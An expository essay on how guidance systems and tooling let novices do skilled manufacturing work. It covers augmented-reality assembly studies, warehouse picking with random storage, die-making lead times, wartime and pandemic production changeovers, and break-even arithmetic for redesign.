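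A locked tool, like other devices that stop the work, protects against a novice's mistakes better than a lamp does. But a faulty sensor can stop the job until someone authorized to override it arrives.

### Instructions laid over the work

Augmented reality adds computer graphics to a person's view of their surroundings. Boeing began a pilot project in 1990 that used it to guide workers assembling bundles of aircraft wiring, but a decade later few researchers had measured whether such guidance helped.

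In an early experiment, reported in *Comparative Effectiveness of Augmented Reality in Object Assembly* (Tang, 2001), 75 students built a model from large toy bricks (Duplo) in 56 steps. At each step they had to find a brick of the right colour and size in an unsorted bin and put it in the right place. Some had a printed manual with one picture per page. Others saw the same pictures on a monitor or in a see-through headset. A final group wore a headset that tracked their head movements, so that a virtual brick appeared where the real one belonged.

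| Instructions | Average time | Errors linked to an earlier error | Isolated errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed manual | 864 s | 7.21 | 2.16 | 9.37 |
| Pictures on a monitor | 686 s | 6.17 | 2.28 | 8.44 |
| Pictures in a headset | 668 s | 7.11 | 2.39 | 9.50 |
| Virtual brick in position | 651 s | 0.21 | 1.42 | 1.63 |

In *Experimental evaluation of augmented reality in object assembly task*, Tang, Owen and colleagues (2002) reported an 82 percent reduction in errors, which matches a comparison with the average of the other three groups. Nearly all of the reduction was in errors that followed from earlier ones. People who work from a picture judge a brick's position partly by the bricks already there, so one misplaced brick can lead to several more. The virtual brick appears in the right place even if its neighbour is wrong. The difference in isolated errors could easily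 have been due to chance.

The virtual brick had less effect on speed. Students who used it finished significantly sooner than those with the manual, but not significantly sooner than those with the monitor or the simpler headset. Much of the time saved may therefore have come from not having to handle a manual. The difference in errors between the virtual brick and monitor groups also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

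Before starting, each student had to line up 18 crosshairs with a mark on the table, a calibration that took 8 to 12 minutes. All four groups did this and wore the headset, so that neither would distort the comparison. In an ordinary workshop, someone with a manual could have started at once. On a single model, the virtual brick saved about three and a half minutes compared with the manual, which is less time than the calibration took.

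Tang also noticed that students with the virtual brick were less likely to go back and correct an earlier mistake. He compared them to military pilots who look at the information projected in front of them and neglect the view outside. A novice who watches only the highlighted spot may miss a fault that the software also fails to detect.

In *Comparing Conventional and Augmented Reality Instructions for Manual Assembly Tasks* (2017), participants worked fastest from paper instructions but made the fewest errors with a Microsoft HoloLens headset.

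### How long the guidance is useful

Tang's students built the model once, but a factory worker may make the same product hundreds of times. Funk tested projected instructions over eleven working days at a large car manufacturer. *Working with Augmented Reality* (Funk, Bächler and colleagues, 2017) also describes the trial. Three of the six workers had assembled engine starters for at least a year. The other three had done assembly work but had never made a starter.

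Each group worked six hours a day at three connected workbenches. For the first three days, a projector showed them which part to take and where to put it. Then Funk turned off the instructions and had them continue for another three days, or two for the experienced group.

| | With projection | Later, without projection |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers, time per starter | 109 s | 74 s |
| Inexperienced workers, time per starter | 114 s | 89 s |
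| Experienced workers, errors | 0 | 0 |
| Inexperienced workers, errors | 5 | 0 |

Funk concluded that continuous projection slowed both groups down. The figures can't establish this, because the projection always came first and everyone had more practice by the second period. Even the experienced workers were new to this set of workbenches. Funk acknowledged that he had not varied the order. If half the workers had started without projection, he could have separated its effect from that of practice.

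After three days, the inexperienced workers could assemble a starter without help or errors, though they took about 20 percent longer than the experienced group. But nobody trained a similar group in the ordinary way, so we can't tell whether three days beside a good colleague would have worked as well.

The software projected instructions and was supposed to show less as workers improved. At the expert level, it was supposed to show nothing unless they made a mistake. However, workers' arms set off false alarms when they crossed the bins, which kept pushing workers back to an easier level. The experienced group completed only 7 percent of its steps at the expert level, and the inexperienced group completed 2 percent. When the projection did switch off, one worker thought the system had crashed. Workers had to press a foot pedal to move to the next instruction, and one said he felt like a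 robot. They thought one day of projection would have been enough.

Practice also reduced the benefit for hospital staff. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), 29 scrub nurses assembled instruments faster with augmented reality than with a paper manual. The less experienced nurses benefited most, and the turning point came at about four to six previous uses. An employer whose product changes every day could therefore benefit much more from such a system than one that makes the same product for a year.

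#### Longer jobs for workers with disabilities

Some workers may benefit from guidance for longer. Funk studied a German sheltered workshop where people with cognitive or mental disabilities made scissors, pliers and furniture. The workshop divided each product into small tasks. Its 93 assembly workplaces averaged about five steps each, with pictures above the bins and supervisors nearby.

Funk asked 15 workers with cognitive disabilities to build Duplo models of increasing size. They built each model once from pictures on a screen and once with a projector that lit up the right bin and drew the outline of the brick where it belonged.

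| Bricks in the model | Time per brick, pictures | Time per brick, projection | Errors per brick, pictures | Errors per brick, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.0 s | 6.7 s | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 9.5 s | 7.2 s | 0.10 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.6 s | 7.2 s | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 24 | 11.5 s | 8.0 s | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 48 | 14.2 s | 7.4 s | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Workers building the largest model made about twelve errors on average with pictures and about one with projection. The researchers corrected any misplaced brick that would have affected later steps, so the gap is unlikely to come from one error causing others, as happened in Tang's experiment. One participant said the other bricks in the picture made it hard to find the right position. The projector showed only the next brick, so a large model was no harder to follow than a small one.

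The largest model had 96 steps, counting picks and placements separately, nearly four times as many as the longest job in the workshop. If the result held for real products, an employer could give these workers longer jobs, undoing some of the division of labour that had made the work possible for them. But Duplo bricks snap together without tools, and a researcher had to advance the instructions whenever a worker's hands blocked the camera. In another of Funk's experiments, projected outlines did not significantly reduce time or errors compared with no visual instructions.

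### Assistants that recognise the work

Funk's camera could detect a hand near a bin. Newer systems also try to recognise the parts, follow the worker's progress and answer questions.

*Snap, Segment, Deploy* (Wen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a wearable assistant for assembling gearboxes. The researchers filmed each part with a phone. Software then cut the parts out of the video and pasted them onto pictures of factories, which produced 4,000 training images without anyone labelling them by hand. The team also wrote a database of facts about each part, which a small language model used to answer the worker's spoken questions.

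Nine people assembled the parts once without the assistant and once following its step-by-step guidance. Average time fell from 542 to 219 seconds. Participants damaged five parts without the assistant and none with it. One person was slower with guidance, taking 354 seconds instead of 93, probably because they already knew the job.

The camera probably doesn't account for most of this improvement, because even the best version of the object detector found only about a quarter of the parts in photographs of real assembly scenes. The prepared sequence of steps may have helped more. Practice is another possible explanation, because Wen and colleagues do not report varying the order of the two rounds. They also compared the assistant with no assistant, so the result doesn't show that the assistant was better than a good printed manual.

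A more careful experiment found much less. Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance*, mounted a camera above a bench where eight employees of their research institute, none with assembly experience, put together and took apart a pneumatic piston. Beforehand, the researchers marked the area of the bench that held each part and tool, trained a detector on 942 photographs, and recorded an expert's hand movements for each of 22 actions. They also wrote down the order of the steps and which ones the worker could do in any order.

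The software could then check whether a worker had taken the right part from the right place, turned it the right way and moved it much as the expert had. If a step failed, the worker had to repeat it. Each worker used three levels of guidance, in varying order. Full guidance highlighted the next part and showed written instructions and a video of the expert. The middle level showed a table of steps. The lowest level showed only the name of the current step and whether the worker had passed it.

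| | Full guidance | Middle level | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed trials | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| Average time | 238 s | 198 s | 178 s |
| Failed steps | 11 | 9 | 9 |

After allowing for practice and other differences between trials, Delphin and colleagues found no effect of guidance on time. The estimate for no guidance ranged from about 11 percent faster to 12 percent slower than full guidance. They detected no difference in failed steps either. Full guidance did make hand movements smoother, with fewer sudden changes and brief stops.

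This experiment comes close to testing instruction separately from redesign. The prepared bench and the automatic checks stayed the same while the amount of instruction changed, and more instruction made the work neither faster nor more accurate. But everyone had used all three levels of instruction by the end of the third trial, so most of the data come from people who had already learned the task. The experimenters also intervened about once every two steps, with clarifications, corrections or manual advances, and their help could have hidden the effect of poor guidance.

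The software that checked the piston rod's orientation was right on only 28.5 percent of test images, even though there were just three possible answers. Some of the recorded failures may therefore have been the software's mistakes.

#### Less preparation, less reliable advice

An expert can prepare a guidance system by doing the job on camera, so nobody has to write out each step. *AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations* (2026) describes a system that uses one model to interpret video and a language model to recommend the next step. Each expert recording lasted about 20 minutes and took about an hour to process. The system recommended the correct next step 76 percent of the time with one recording and 84 percent with four.

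Accuracy of 84 percent may be enough for a worker who can recognise bad advice, but a novice who followed every recommendation would soon go wrong. If errors were independent, the chance that ten recommendations were all correct would be 0.84^10, or about 17 percent. The true figure could be higher or lower, because a system that misidentified the current step might make several related errors. The evaluation used only one separate recording of the job.

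A worker following an ordinary video has to match somebody else's tools and table to their own. Image and video generators can reduce this preparation. *Generative Tutorial* (2026) tested an augmented-reality system that generates pictures and short videos of the next action in the user's own surroundings. In a laboratory study with 24 participants, people did better work and moved on to the next step sooner with the system than with guidance made in advance. The generated images sometimes contained errors, which affected how people interpreted them. A novice could try to copy an impossible picture that an experienced worker might disregard.

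Blind people who used general AI tools to assemble and repair products had much more trouble. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) found false information in 64 percent of the AI responses. The tools often left out the tactile details that users needed to identify a part, and uploading a photograph frequently made the advice worse. Participants spent 20 to 30 percent of their time asking for clarification. Sighted novices would probably do better because they could check much of the advice by looking. But the study shows what can happen when neither the product nor the workplace has been prepared for AI instructions.

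Even a much better model would need some information about the workplace. It may recognise a bolt without any preparation, but it can't tell from the bolt that engineers changed the required torque last week. According to *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), smart glasses for industrial work have to identify the current step, the right tool, what the worker has already completed and what is permitted next. Gloves, dust, blocked views and outdated procedures can interfere.

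### One order through a warehouse

Warehouse software can direct a worker's whole shift. When a packet of tea reaches the warehouse, a worker scans its barcode, puts it in any compartment with enough room and scans the compartment's barcode too. The tea may end up next to a toy and a pair of gloves, with more of the same tea in another aisle. This is called random storage, and it saves space because the warehouse doesn't have to keep a shelf empty for the next delivery of tea.

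When an order arrives, software selects a compartment for each item, combines the order with others and arranges the stops to reduce walking. A handheld scanner shows a worker, called a picker, where to go first. The picker scans the compartment, takes out the item and scans that as well. The scanner gives a warning if either barcode is wrong and otherwise shows the next location. The picker puts the item in a numbered container, which a conveyor carries to a packer, whose screen shows which size of box to use. In some warehouses, robots bring the shelves to the picker.

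In a warehouse with fixed locations, an experienced picker remembers where the tea is and may know a quicker route to it. Random storage makes that memory useless, because once a compartment is empty, something else goes into it, and the next delivery of tea goes elsewhere. In a warehouse with 10,000 compartments, a picker searching for one packet would look in 5,000 on average. At ten seconds each, that would take almost 14 hours, and a veteran would be no faster than a newcomer. With the compartment's number, either can walk straight to it.

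Scanning also means the picker doesn't have to recognise the product. A newcomer who has never seen that brand of charger can compare barcodes as reliably as someone who has packed thousands. The experienced picker may still be better at walking efficiently, handling awkward objects and noticing damage, but no longer has the advantage of knowing the stock.

The scans also record the time of each pick, so managers can calculate how many items someone picks in an hour and set a target. Where robots or conveyors bring the work, the equipment can set the pace, as Ford's chain did. Neither targets nor machine pacing is necessary for deskilling, because the same scanner would guide a picker whom nobody was timing. Any claim about the software's effect on a warehouse's injury rate therefore has to separate the guidance from the pace. Package weight, shelf height and staff experience also affect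 injuries. Comparing the same building before and after a change in targets would be more informative than comparing two companies.

High turnover is also hard to interpret. Workers may leave because the work is monotonous or tiring, but a warehouse that can train replacements quickly, as Ford could at Highland Park, has less reason to keep them.

#### Directions, barcodes and shelves

Funk built a model warehouse that helps separate the effect of the directions from the effect of the shelf layout. It had 30 numbered compartments, each holding ten identical Lego bricks, and the arrangement followed no pattern. Participants tried four kinds of directions: a paper list, recorded speech, a headset that displayed a trail of circles leading to the compartment, and a cart with a projector that lit up the compartment. They made only three practice picks before using each one.

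The cart was faster than the paper list, although both gave people the same information. The projector removed the need to read a number and find it on the shelves. But none of the four methods required participants to know where anything was. They could pick from paper because somebody had already numbered the compartments and recorded what was in each. Funk kept the shelves close together to minimise walking, so the experiment could not measure how much time a good route would save.

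A printed list works in a warehouse with 30 compartments whose contents stay put. It would soon be out of date in a large warehouse with random storage, where the contents change all day. Software has to update the record there after every delivery and every pick, and it can do so only because workers scan the barcodes. Since pickers couldn't find items without both the software and the barcodes, it makes little sense to give each a separate percentage of the credit for deskilling the picker's job.

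This dependence makes storage errors especially troublesome. If a worker scans one compartment and puts the tea in the next, the picker will go to the wrong place. In a warehouse with fixed locations, an experienced person might guess where the tea had gone. With random storage, the picker can check the neighbouring compartments, but if the tea isn't there, the warehouse has effectively lost it until somebody counts the stock.

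## How long tooling takes to make

A warehouse can quickly print the barcode labels that guide its newcomers, but a factory may wait most of a year for the dies that let newcomers press car doors. Much of that time goes into correcting the dies after the first parts come out wrong.

### From drawing to approved part

General Motors uses three dies to make the outer panel of a car's hood, according to Gardner Web's *GM's Metal Fabricating Division Stamps Its Approval of CAD/CAM*. The draw die presses a flat sheet into shape, the trim die cuts off the surplus and the flange die bends the edges.

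A process planner first decides which operations the part needs and in what order. Designers then work out the shape of each die, programmers write the instructions for the machine tools, and the toolmaker orders steel and castings. The machines cut each die roughly to shape. Heat treatment then relieves stresses that could later distort the metal, and the machines take the final cuts. Toolmakers assemble the die and finish it by hand.

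The next stage is try-out. The toolmakers press some parts, measure them, correct the die and press some more. After delivery, the customer tests the die in its own press and decides whether to approve the part.

The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Tools, Dies, and Industrial Molds* (2002), a report to Congress, collected typical lead times from people in the industry:

| Tooling for | Earlier lead time | Lead time in 2002 |
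|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1 to 2 years (about 1997) | 9 months or less |
| Household appliances | Up to 30 weeks (a few years before) | As little as 16 weeks |
| Plastic packaging and medical equipment | 18 to 24 weeks (about 1992) | 10 to 12 weeks |

The last row covers molds. These estimates come from interviews and are now more than twenty years old. Lead times kept falling after 2002, at least in some firms. The owner of a Canadian company that designs dies for car parts told MetalForming (2011) that new projects took as little as 14 weeks, down from 24 a few years earlier.

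Fixtures and simple jigs usually take less time to make than dies, but not always. Volkswagen's Autoeuropa plant in Portugal used to wait five to eight weeks for small assembly jigs from outside suppliers. A large metal tool for trimming and drilling aircraft wings typically took about three months.

#### A calendar for one set of dies

Toolmakers save time by overlapping the stages. The U.S. International Trade Commission found that some toolmakers ordered steel and started machining before the customer had approved the final design. Try-out is harder to overlap because it needs a finished die. *Integrating 3D Non-Contact Measurement in the Die Tryout Business Process* (Hammett, Geddes and Guzman, 2008) cites earlier findings that try-out at the toolmaker's shop takes nine to fourteen weeks for car-body parts of medium or high complexity.

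The calendar below allows twelve weeks for try-out and fits the whole project into nine months. The other durations are invented but plausible.

| Stage | Weeks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Process planning | 1–3 | 3 weeks |
| Tool design | 3–9 | 7 weeks |
| Ordering and receiving steel and castings | 5–11 | 7 weeks |
| Programming the machine tools | 7–12 | 6 weeks |
| Machining | 9–20 | 12 weeks |
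| Assembly and hand finishing | 18–22 | 5 weeks |
| Try-out and correction | 23–34 | 12 weeks |
| Delivery | 35 | 1 week |
| Customer's try-out and approval | 36–38 | 3 weeks |

Overlapping these stages cuts the total time from 56 weeks to 38, but it is risky. If the customer changes the design in week 15, the toolmaker may already have cut away metal that the new design needs. According to the Commission, such changes can add 15 to 20 percent to the time, or six to eight weeks here. They cause more trouble when the toolmaker is overseas, because the customer often asks for them after the tool has been shipped, and another firm then has to alter it.

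On this calendar, faster design alone would save little time. If software could do the planning, design and programming instantly, it would eliminate 16 weeks of work, but the project would finish only four weeks sooner because the toolmaker already orders steel in week 5. Cutting try-out from twelve weeks to four would save twice as much. Better design software could therefore help most by getting the first die closer to the right shape.

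Planning can take much longer if the customer asks for something impossible. The Fabricator, a trade magazine, describes a fictional but realistic project in which a die shop warns a customer that a part needs more gently rounded corners. The customer disagrees, and the argument uses up 65 percent of the time for designing and building the die. The customer then accepts the rounder corners, and the shop delivers an acceptable part six weeks late.

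### What the first parts reveal

Sheet metal springs back a little after a press bends it, so the designer has to make the die bend it too far. The extra bend needed depends on the metal's strength and thickness, and on how it slides over the die. If the designer allows for 2 degrees of springback on a flange 100 mm long and the metal springs back 3 degrees, the edge will be about 1.7 mm out of place. The manufacturers that Hammett and colleagues surveyed typically allowed only 0.5 mm either way on the critical surfaces where a major panel meets another part.

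Simulating the pressing before building the die has reduced the number of corrections. But The Fabricator's *Three tips for reducing die tryout time in stamping* warns that simulations typically leave out heat, the bending of the press and die under load, forming speed, and changes in friction. A part can come out wrong even when its drawing is correct, because the drawing doesn't specify how a particular batch of steel will behave in a particular press.

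Hammett and colleagues cite earlier findings that try-out usually takes five to nine rounds. If five rounds take nine weeks and nine take fourteen, each round lasts a little more than a week and a half. Adding toolmakers would not let the shop do the rounds at the same time, because each correction depends on measurements of the part from the previous round. A correction can also create a new error, since grinding the die to fix one flange may change how the metal flows into another.

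Some of the corrections are unnecessary. A thin panel that is slightly out of shape may bend into the right position when workers weld it to a stiffer one. The manufacturers said that more than 90 percent of parts were approved only after somebody widened a tolerance or changed a target dimension. Buckingham noticed the same habit in the 1920s. If manufacturers could tell early which errors were harmless, they could skip some rounds of correction.

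Hammett and colleagues recommended assembling the imperfect parts to see which errors mattered. They also recommended scanning each part's whole surface instead of checking a few points, so that toolmakers could plan all the corrections together. A team that did this needed only one round of physical rework on a panel from below a car's windscreen. If each round takes a week and a half, going from five rounds to one would save about six weeks. But this was one successful case, chosen by the people who developed the method.

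Approval rules also affect how long tooling takes. One of the three car manufacturers in the survey required every measured point on a part to be within its limits, while the other two accepted a part with a little over 80 percent of its points within limits. The same die could therefore pass at one company and go back to the toolmaker at another.

A production line for novices also needs testing with novices, who may make mistakes the toolmaker did not foresee. If they do, the toolmaker has to correct the fixture and test it again.

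### Three changeovers

A factory that changes to a new product may need thousands of tools at once. How long they take to make depends largely on how much of the product, equipment and method somebody has already worked out.

#### From the Model T to the Model A

Ford built the last Model T of its main production run on 26 May 1927, before its engineers had finished designing the Model A. On 10 August Edsel Ford, the company's president, announced that they had solved the problems of design and manufacture. The first Model A came off the line in October, and Ford showed the car to the public on 2 December. Output remained well below the Model T's for much of 1928, and Ford did not build its millionth Model A until February 1929.

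Ford already had the moving line, experienced managers and a system of gauges. But almost every part of the car was new, so Ford's engineers had to rebuild or replace many of the single-purpose machines. The company also moved final assembly from Highland Park to its River Rouge plant, so tooling did not cause all of the delay.

In late 1928 Chevrolet changed from a four-cylinder engine to a six-cylinder one in about three weeks. Hounshell attributes the speed partly to Chevrolet's machine tools, which were less specialised than Ford's, and partly to preparation before the shutdown. The three weeks therefore count only the time production was stopped, and the tools took much longer to make. Ford could not prepare this way because it stopped making the old car before it had finished designing the new one.

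#### Willow Run

In January 1941, Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated Aircraft in San Diego to see how it made the B-24 bomber. Sherman and Shackman recount in *Willow Run's Glory Days* that he found workers fitting major components individually, so that no two aircraft were alike. Overnight he sketched a factory that would finish one bomber an hour.

Ford broke ground at Willow Run, Michigan, on 18 April 1941 and began production that November, but the first complete bomber did not come off the line until about September 1942. Nine hundred people worked day and night to design the tooling, which included more than 30,000 dies.

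| Period | B-24s from Willow Run |
|---|---|
| All of 1942 | 56, most of them assembled elsewhere |
| January 1943 | 31 |
| June 1943 | 190 |
| March 1944 | 453 |

The March figure works out to one aircraft every 62 working minutes. Ford took about 17 months from breaking ground to the first complete bomber and another 18 to reach the rate Sorensen had planned. William Knudsen, who helped direct war production, expected a similar schedule for such programmes. USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II* reports that he allowed 18 months to get the tools in place and 18 more to reach peak output. By comparison, a Liberty ship yard needed about a year to get properly into production.

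Ford started with Consolidated's design for the B-24 bomber, but there was little production experience to draw on. According to Samantha Quigley, a writer on the plant's history, Consolidated had completed only seven B-24s when the government decided to expand production. Ford's engineers had to redesign parts for mass production. For example, Consolidated made a pivot in the landing gear from about half a dozen steel pieces, two large tubes and some flat plates, with nearly a hundred welds that each needed an X-ray. Ford replaced this assembly with three castings.

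Ford also applied its car production methods to the B-24. Its engineers divided the aircraft into 11 major assemblies and 69 subassemblies, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company Manual Containing Material Control Flow Chart*. Hagerty's *Watch Ford’s Willow Run plant churn out a B-24 every 55 minutes* describes huge fixtures that held large sections for machining.

Some of Ford's habits did not suit aircraft. General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) reports that Consolidated's engineers had to warn Ford not to make holes in aluminium parts too large or too long. Makers of car fenders did this to leave room for adjustment by hand. Ford's car bodies evidently still needed some fitting, despite Sorensen's contempt for hand-fitted aircraft.

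Ford also replaced the soft metal dies usual in aircraft factories with hard steel ones. According to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, the steel dies were more precise, lasted longer and did not harm the aluminium. But the historian Irving Holley wrote in *Buying Aircraft* (1964) that Ford had 29,000 dies and used no more than about 15,000 of them. If he was right, toolmakers spent much of that first year and a half on dies that Ford never used.

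Hard tooling was particularly awkward because the Air Forces kept changing the bomber. *The Production Record*, a chapter of their official history, explains that different theatres of war needed different guns, armour and equipment. The Air Forces therefore let factories keep producing a basic model and had separate centres modify the finished aircraft. At their peak these centres employed more than 45,000 people. Assembly-line output figures therefore omit a great deal of the work needed to prepare the aircraft for combat.

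According to the same history, Ford started production later than most aircraft makers and needed more of their help than it had expected. It also says that assembly lines let the industry use unskilled people whom it could probably never have trained in time to do the varied work of a 1939 aircraft worker. At Willow Run, a housing shortage added to the delay caused by tooling. The plant needed tens of thousands of workers, and by early 1942 there were no rooms to rent within fifteen miles.

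#### Ventilators in 2020

When hospitals feared a shortage of ventilators in the spring of 2020, General Motors joined Ventec, a small manufacturer that already had an approved design. They began talking in mid-March and delivered the first ventilators from a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, on 17 April. By the end of August they had made 30,000.

Ford worked with GE Healthcare on a simple ventilator that ran on air pressure without electricity. Its designer, Airon, had been making about three a day. Ford started production on 20 April and had made 50,000 by the end of August, about eight weeks later than planned.

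| | Model A | Willow Run | GM and Ventec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly new | The car, much of the machinery, the place of final assembly | The factory, the tooling, the workforce | The assembly line and the workers' tasks |
| Mostly borrowed | Line methods, managers, gauges | The aircraft's design, line methods | The ventilator's design, the building |
| Time to first product | 5 months after the last Model T | 17 months after breaking ground | About 4 weeks after talks began |

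The ventilator programmes were so much faster partly because the car companies mainly assembled parts from suppliers and did not have to press and machine a whole product. They also needed to make tens of thousands of ventilators rather than millions, so much of the work could stay manual. These programmes are good evidence that a capable manufacturer can teach its workforce to assemble an existing product within weeks, but much weaker evidence of how quickly it could design a new product and make all the tools for it. In Britain, Dyson designed a new ventilator that never reached hospitals, partly because demand fell.

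A government can shorten the wait for tooling by paying for preparation in advance. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* notes that from 1927 the US War Department sought approval for "educational orders", production contracts meant to give manufacturers experience with unfamiliar weapons. Planners already expected that tooling could cause serious delays.

### Faster tools

Factories can now print some jigs and fixtures in plastic instead of having a machine shop make them. The printer manufacturer Ultimaker published these figures for two jigs at Volkswagen's Autoeuropa plant:

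| | From a supplier | Printed at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Jig for positioning a badge | €400, 35 days | €10, 4 days |
| Jig for protecting a wheel | €800, 56 days | €21, 10 days |

Ultimaker had an obvious interest in these results, and some of the saving must come from no longer waiting for a supplier to schedule the order. But the advantage for this kind of jig is so large that it would still be substantial if the results were considerably exaggerated. Plastic is strong enough because the jigs only have to guide a worker's hand or keep a tool from scratching the paint. If workers find a problem with the first version, the plant can print a second within days, which also makes try-out faster.

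Printing can also work for very large tools. In 2016 Oak Ridge National Laboratory used plastic reinforced with carbon fibre to print a trim-and-drill tool more than 5 metres long for Boeing's 777X wing. Printing took 30 hours, while getting a metal tool would have taken about three months. The 30 hours don't include design, testing or the machining that large printed tools usually need to make their surfaces accurate, so the comparison exaggerates the time saved. Plastic wears, bends under load and expands more than steel as it warms. Printed drill jigs therefore often need metal bushings, and fixtures that have to resist heavy cutting are usually better made of metal.

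Steel molds are harder to replace with printed ones. A printed plastic mold can be ready within days, but hot plastic enters it under high pressure, so it may fail after a few dozen to a few hundred parts, while a steel mold can make hundreds of thousands. Steel also conducts heat more than a hundred times better than plastic, so parts made in a printed mold take longer to cool and may shrink differently. These parts can show that two pieces fit together, but they don't show exactly what the steel mold will produce, so the steel mold still needs its own try-out.

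Soft metal dies also wear out quickly. In *State Of The Art Processes*, a description of its services, the supplier AK Stamping offers prototype tools that take three to five days to make and last for about 1,000 strokes. A manufacturer that wanted 50,000 parts would need about fifty of them. Whether a hard die is worth the wait and the expense depends on how many parts the factory needs.

With adjustable fixtures, a shop doesn't have to make a new tool for each product. It can bolt standard stops and clamps to a plate with a grid of holes, then rearrange them for the next job. This takes hours rather than weeks if the shop already owns the parts. But someone has to position the parts correctly each time, so setting up the fixture takes skill even if using it doesn't. Dies can use standard components too, and The Fabricator's *Accelerating diemaking* lists modular dies among the ways to shorten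 the work.

Manufacturers can start production before all the tools are ready. MetalForming reports that a Canadian company's customers often wanted early parts within about seven weeks, half the time its fastest complete projects took. Toolmakers made these parts in the hard forming dies and cut the edges with a laser, so they didn't have to wait for the trim die.

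## How much output redesign needs to pay

A die or fixture pays for itself when the savings on all the parts made with it add up to its price. The number of units at which this happens is the break-even volume:

break-even volume = fixed cost of the redesign ÷ saving per unit

Suppose a skilled worker on $40 an hour takes half an hour to make a part, so the labour costs $20. With $60,000 of tooling, a novice on $20 an hour can make it in 15 minutes, for $5. The tooling saves $15 a part, so it pays for itself after 60,000 ÷ 15 = 4,000 parts. The factory could instead spend $3,000 on designing and printing a plastic fixture. With the fixture, the novice takes half an hour, which costs $10. This saves $10 a part, so the fixture pays for itself after 300 parts.

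The tooling costs $57,000 more than the printed fixture and saves $5 more on each part, so it is the better choice only above 57,000 ÷ 5 = 11,400 parts. A factory that expects to make 5,000 parts would pass the tooling's break-even point of 4,000 and come out $15,000 ahead, but with the fixture it would come out $47,000 ahead.

The saving per part can be very small. SAE International's *tooling decisions play major role in cost turnaround time* (2018) describes a metal ceiling fitting that takes two minutes to make with four separate bends, or 30 seconds or less with a die that makes all the bends in one stroke. At $20 an hour, a minute and a half of labour is worth 50 cents. If the die cost $20,000, the factory would have to make 40,000 fittings to recover the money.

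Tools also cost money after the factory has bought them. Ham (1968), an industrial engineer writing for a United Nations agency, included interest, insurance, taxes, maintenance and the cost of setting up each production run. Suppose the $60,000 tooling lasts three years, interest and the other yearly charges come to 15 percent of its price, and set-ups cost $2,000 a year. The total cost is $93,000, and the break-even volume rises from 4,000 to 6,200. Ham also assumed that overhead falls in proportion to the labour saved, which overstates the saving if the factory pays as much for rent and management as before.

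### When speed matters more than money

Sometimes a buyer cares mainly about how soon the units arrive. For example, a skilled team could start making a larger product today, at 40 a week. A tooled line could make 100 a week, but its tools would take 20 weeks to make. That is quick for dies but slow for simple jigs.

| After | Skilled team | Tooled line |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 800 | 0 |
| 30 weeks | 1,200 | 1,000 |
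| 33⅓ weeks | 1,333 | 1,333 |
| 40 weeks | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 52 weeks | 2,080 | 3,200 |

When the line starts, it is 800 units behind. It gains 60 a week, so it needs another 13⅓ weeks to catch up. In general:

weeks to catch up = lead time × line's weekly output ÷ (line's weekly output − team's weekly output)

Here that is 20 × 100 ÷ 60, or about 33 weeks. Multiplying by the team's output of 40 units a week gives the second threshold, about 1,333 units. The team finishes an order of 1,000 units in 25 weeks and the line in 30, but an order of 2,000 takes the team 50 weeks and the line 40.

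This assumes the line runs at full speed from its first day, which new lines rarely do. If its output rose steadily from nothing to 100 a week over ten weeks, it would lose 500 units, the same as starting five weeks later. It would catch up after about 42 weeks and 1,667 units.

The factory may be able to keep its skilled team working while other people make the tools. It would then have its 800 units in week 20 and could switch to the line without falling behind. The threshold matters most when the same skilled people would have to do both jobs.

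### Design changes, variety and scrap

Both thresholds assume that the product doesn't change and that there is no extra waste. Suppose the customer changes the design soon after the line starts, and altering the tools costs $20,000 and stops the line for six weeks. The skilled team loses almost no time because it can work from a new drawing. The first threshold rises to 80,000 ÷ 15 = 5,333 units. For the second, the lead time effectively rises from 20 weeks to 26.

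If customers want four versions, each version may need its own tools. SAE International recommends using the same hard tooling for a "family" of products to keep costs down. Suppose the four versions share the $60,000 tooling and each needs another $10,000 of special tools. The total is $100,000, so the factory needs to make 6,667 units to break even. If changing between versions takes one day of each five-day week, the line's output also falls from 100 to 80.

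Scrap reduces the saving on each good unit. If novices on the line spoil three more units per hundred than the skilled team, and each spoiled unit wastes $100, the saving falls by about $3, to $12.

| | Units to recover $60,000 of tooling | Time for the line to catch up | Units made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 4,000 | 33 weeks | 1,333 |
| One design change | 5,333 | 43 weeks | 1,733 |
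| Four versions | 6,667 | 40 weeks | 1,600 |
| 3 percent more scrap | 5,000 | 34 weeks | 1,361 |

The order could be different with other figures. But a little extra scrap usually matters more for cost than for time, because the factory loses the material in a spoiled unit as well as the few minutes spent on it. Scrap can also favour redesign. If a fixture prevented three spoiled units in every hundred, it would save $18 and the tooling would pay for itself after 3,333 units.

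The factory has to estimate all of this before it orders the tools. *Economics of Tooling for Interchangeable Production* (1924), an engineering paper, states that tooling planners must know how many parts the factory will make each day and in total. If the factory buys dies for a run of 10,000 units and customers buy only 2,000, it can't get its money back by selling the dies, because they can't make anything else.

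### How many parts factories make at a time

Most metal parts are probably made in batches too small for special machines. *Programmable Automation Technologies*, a chapter of a 1984 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put mass production at 20 percent of the metal parts made in the United States and batch production at 75 percent. The evidence for the 75 percent figure is poor. It became widely known in the industry through the writings of M. E. Merchant, who told the Office he had lost track of its source, though he and other experts still thought it a good rough estimate. For a large, complex part, a batch meant 10 to 300 pieces.

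Recent surveys of American machine shops give similar numbers. In Modern Machine Shop's *2025 MMS Custom Report Sample* (2025), the median batch was 50 parts in one group of shops and 100 in the other, and the median shop in each group handled several hundred different parts. The magazine's *Executive Summary* for 2014 gave median batches of 37 and 50. These surveys cover shops that mostly do work for other companies and that chose to take part, so we can learn little about car factories from them.

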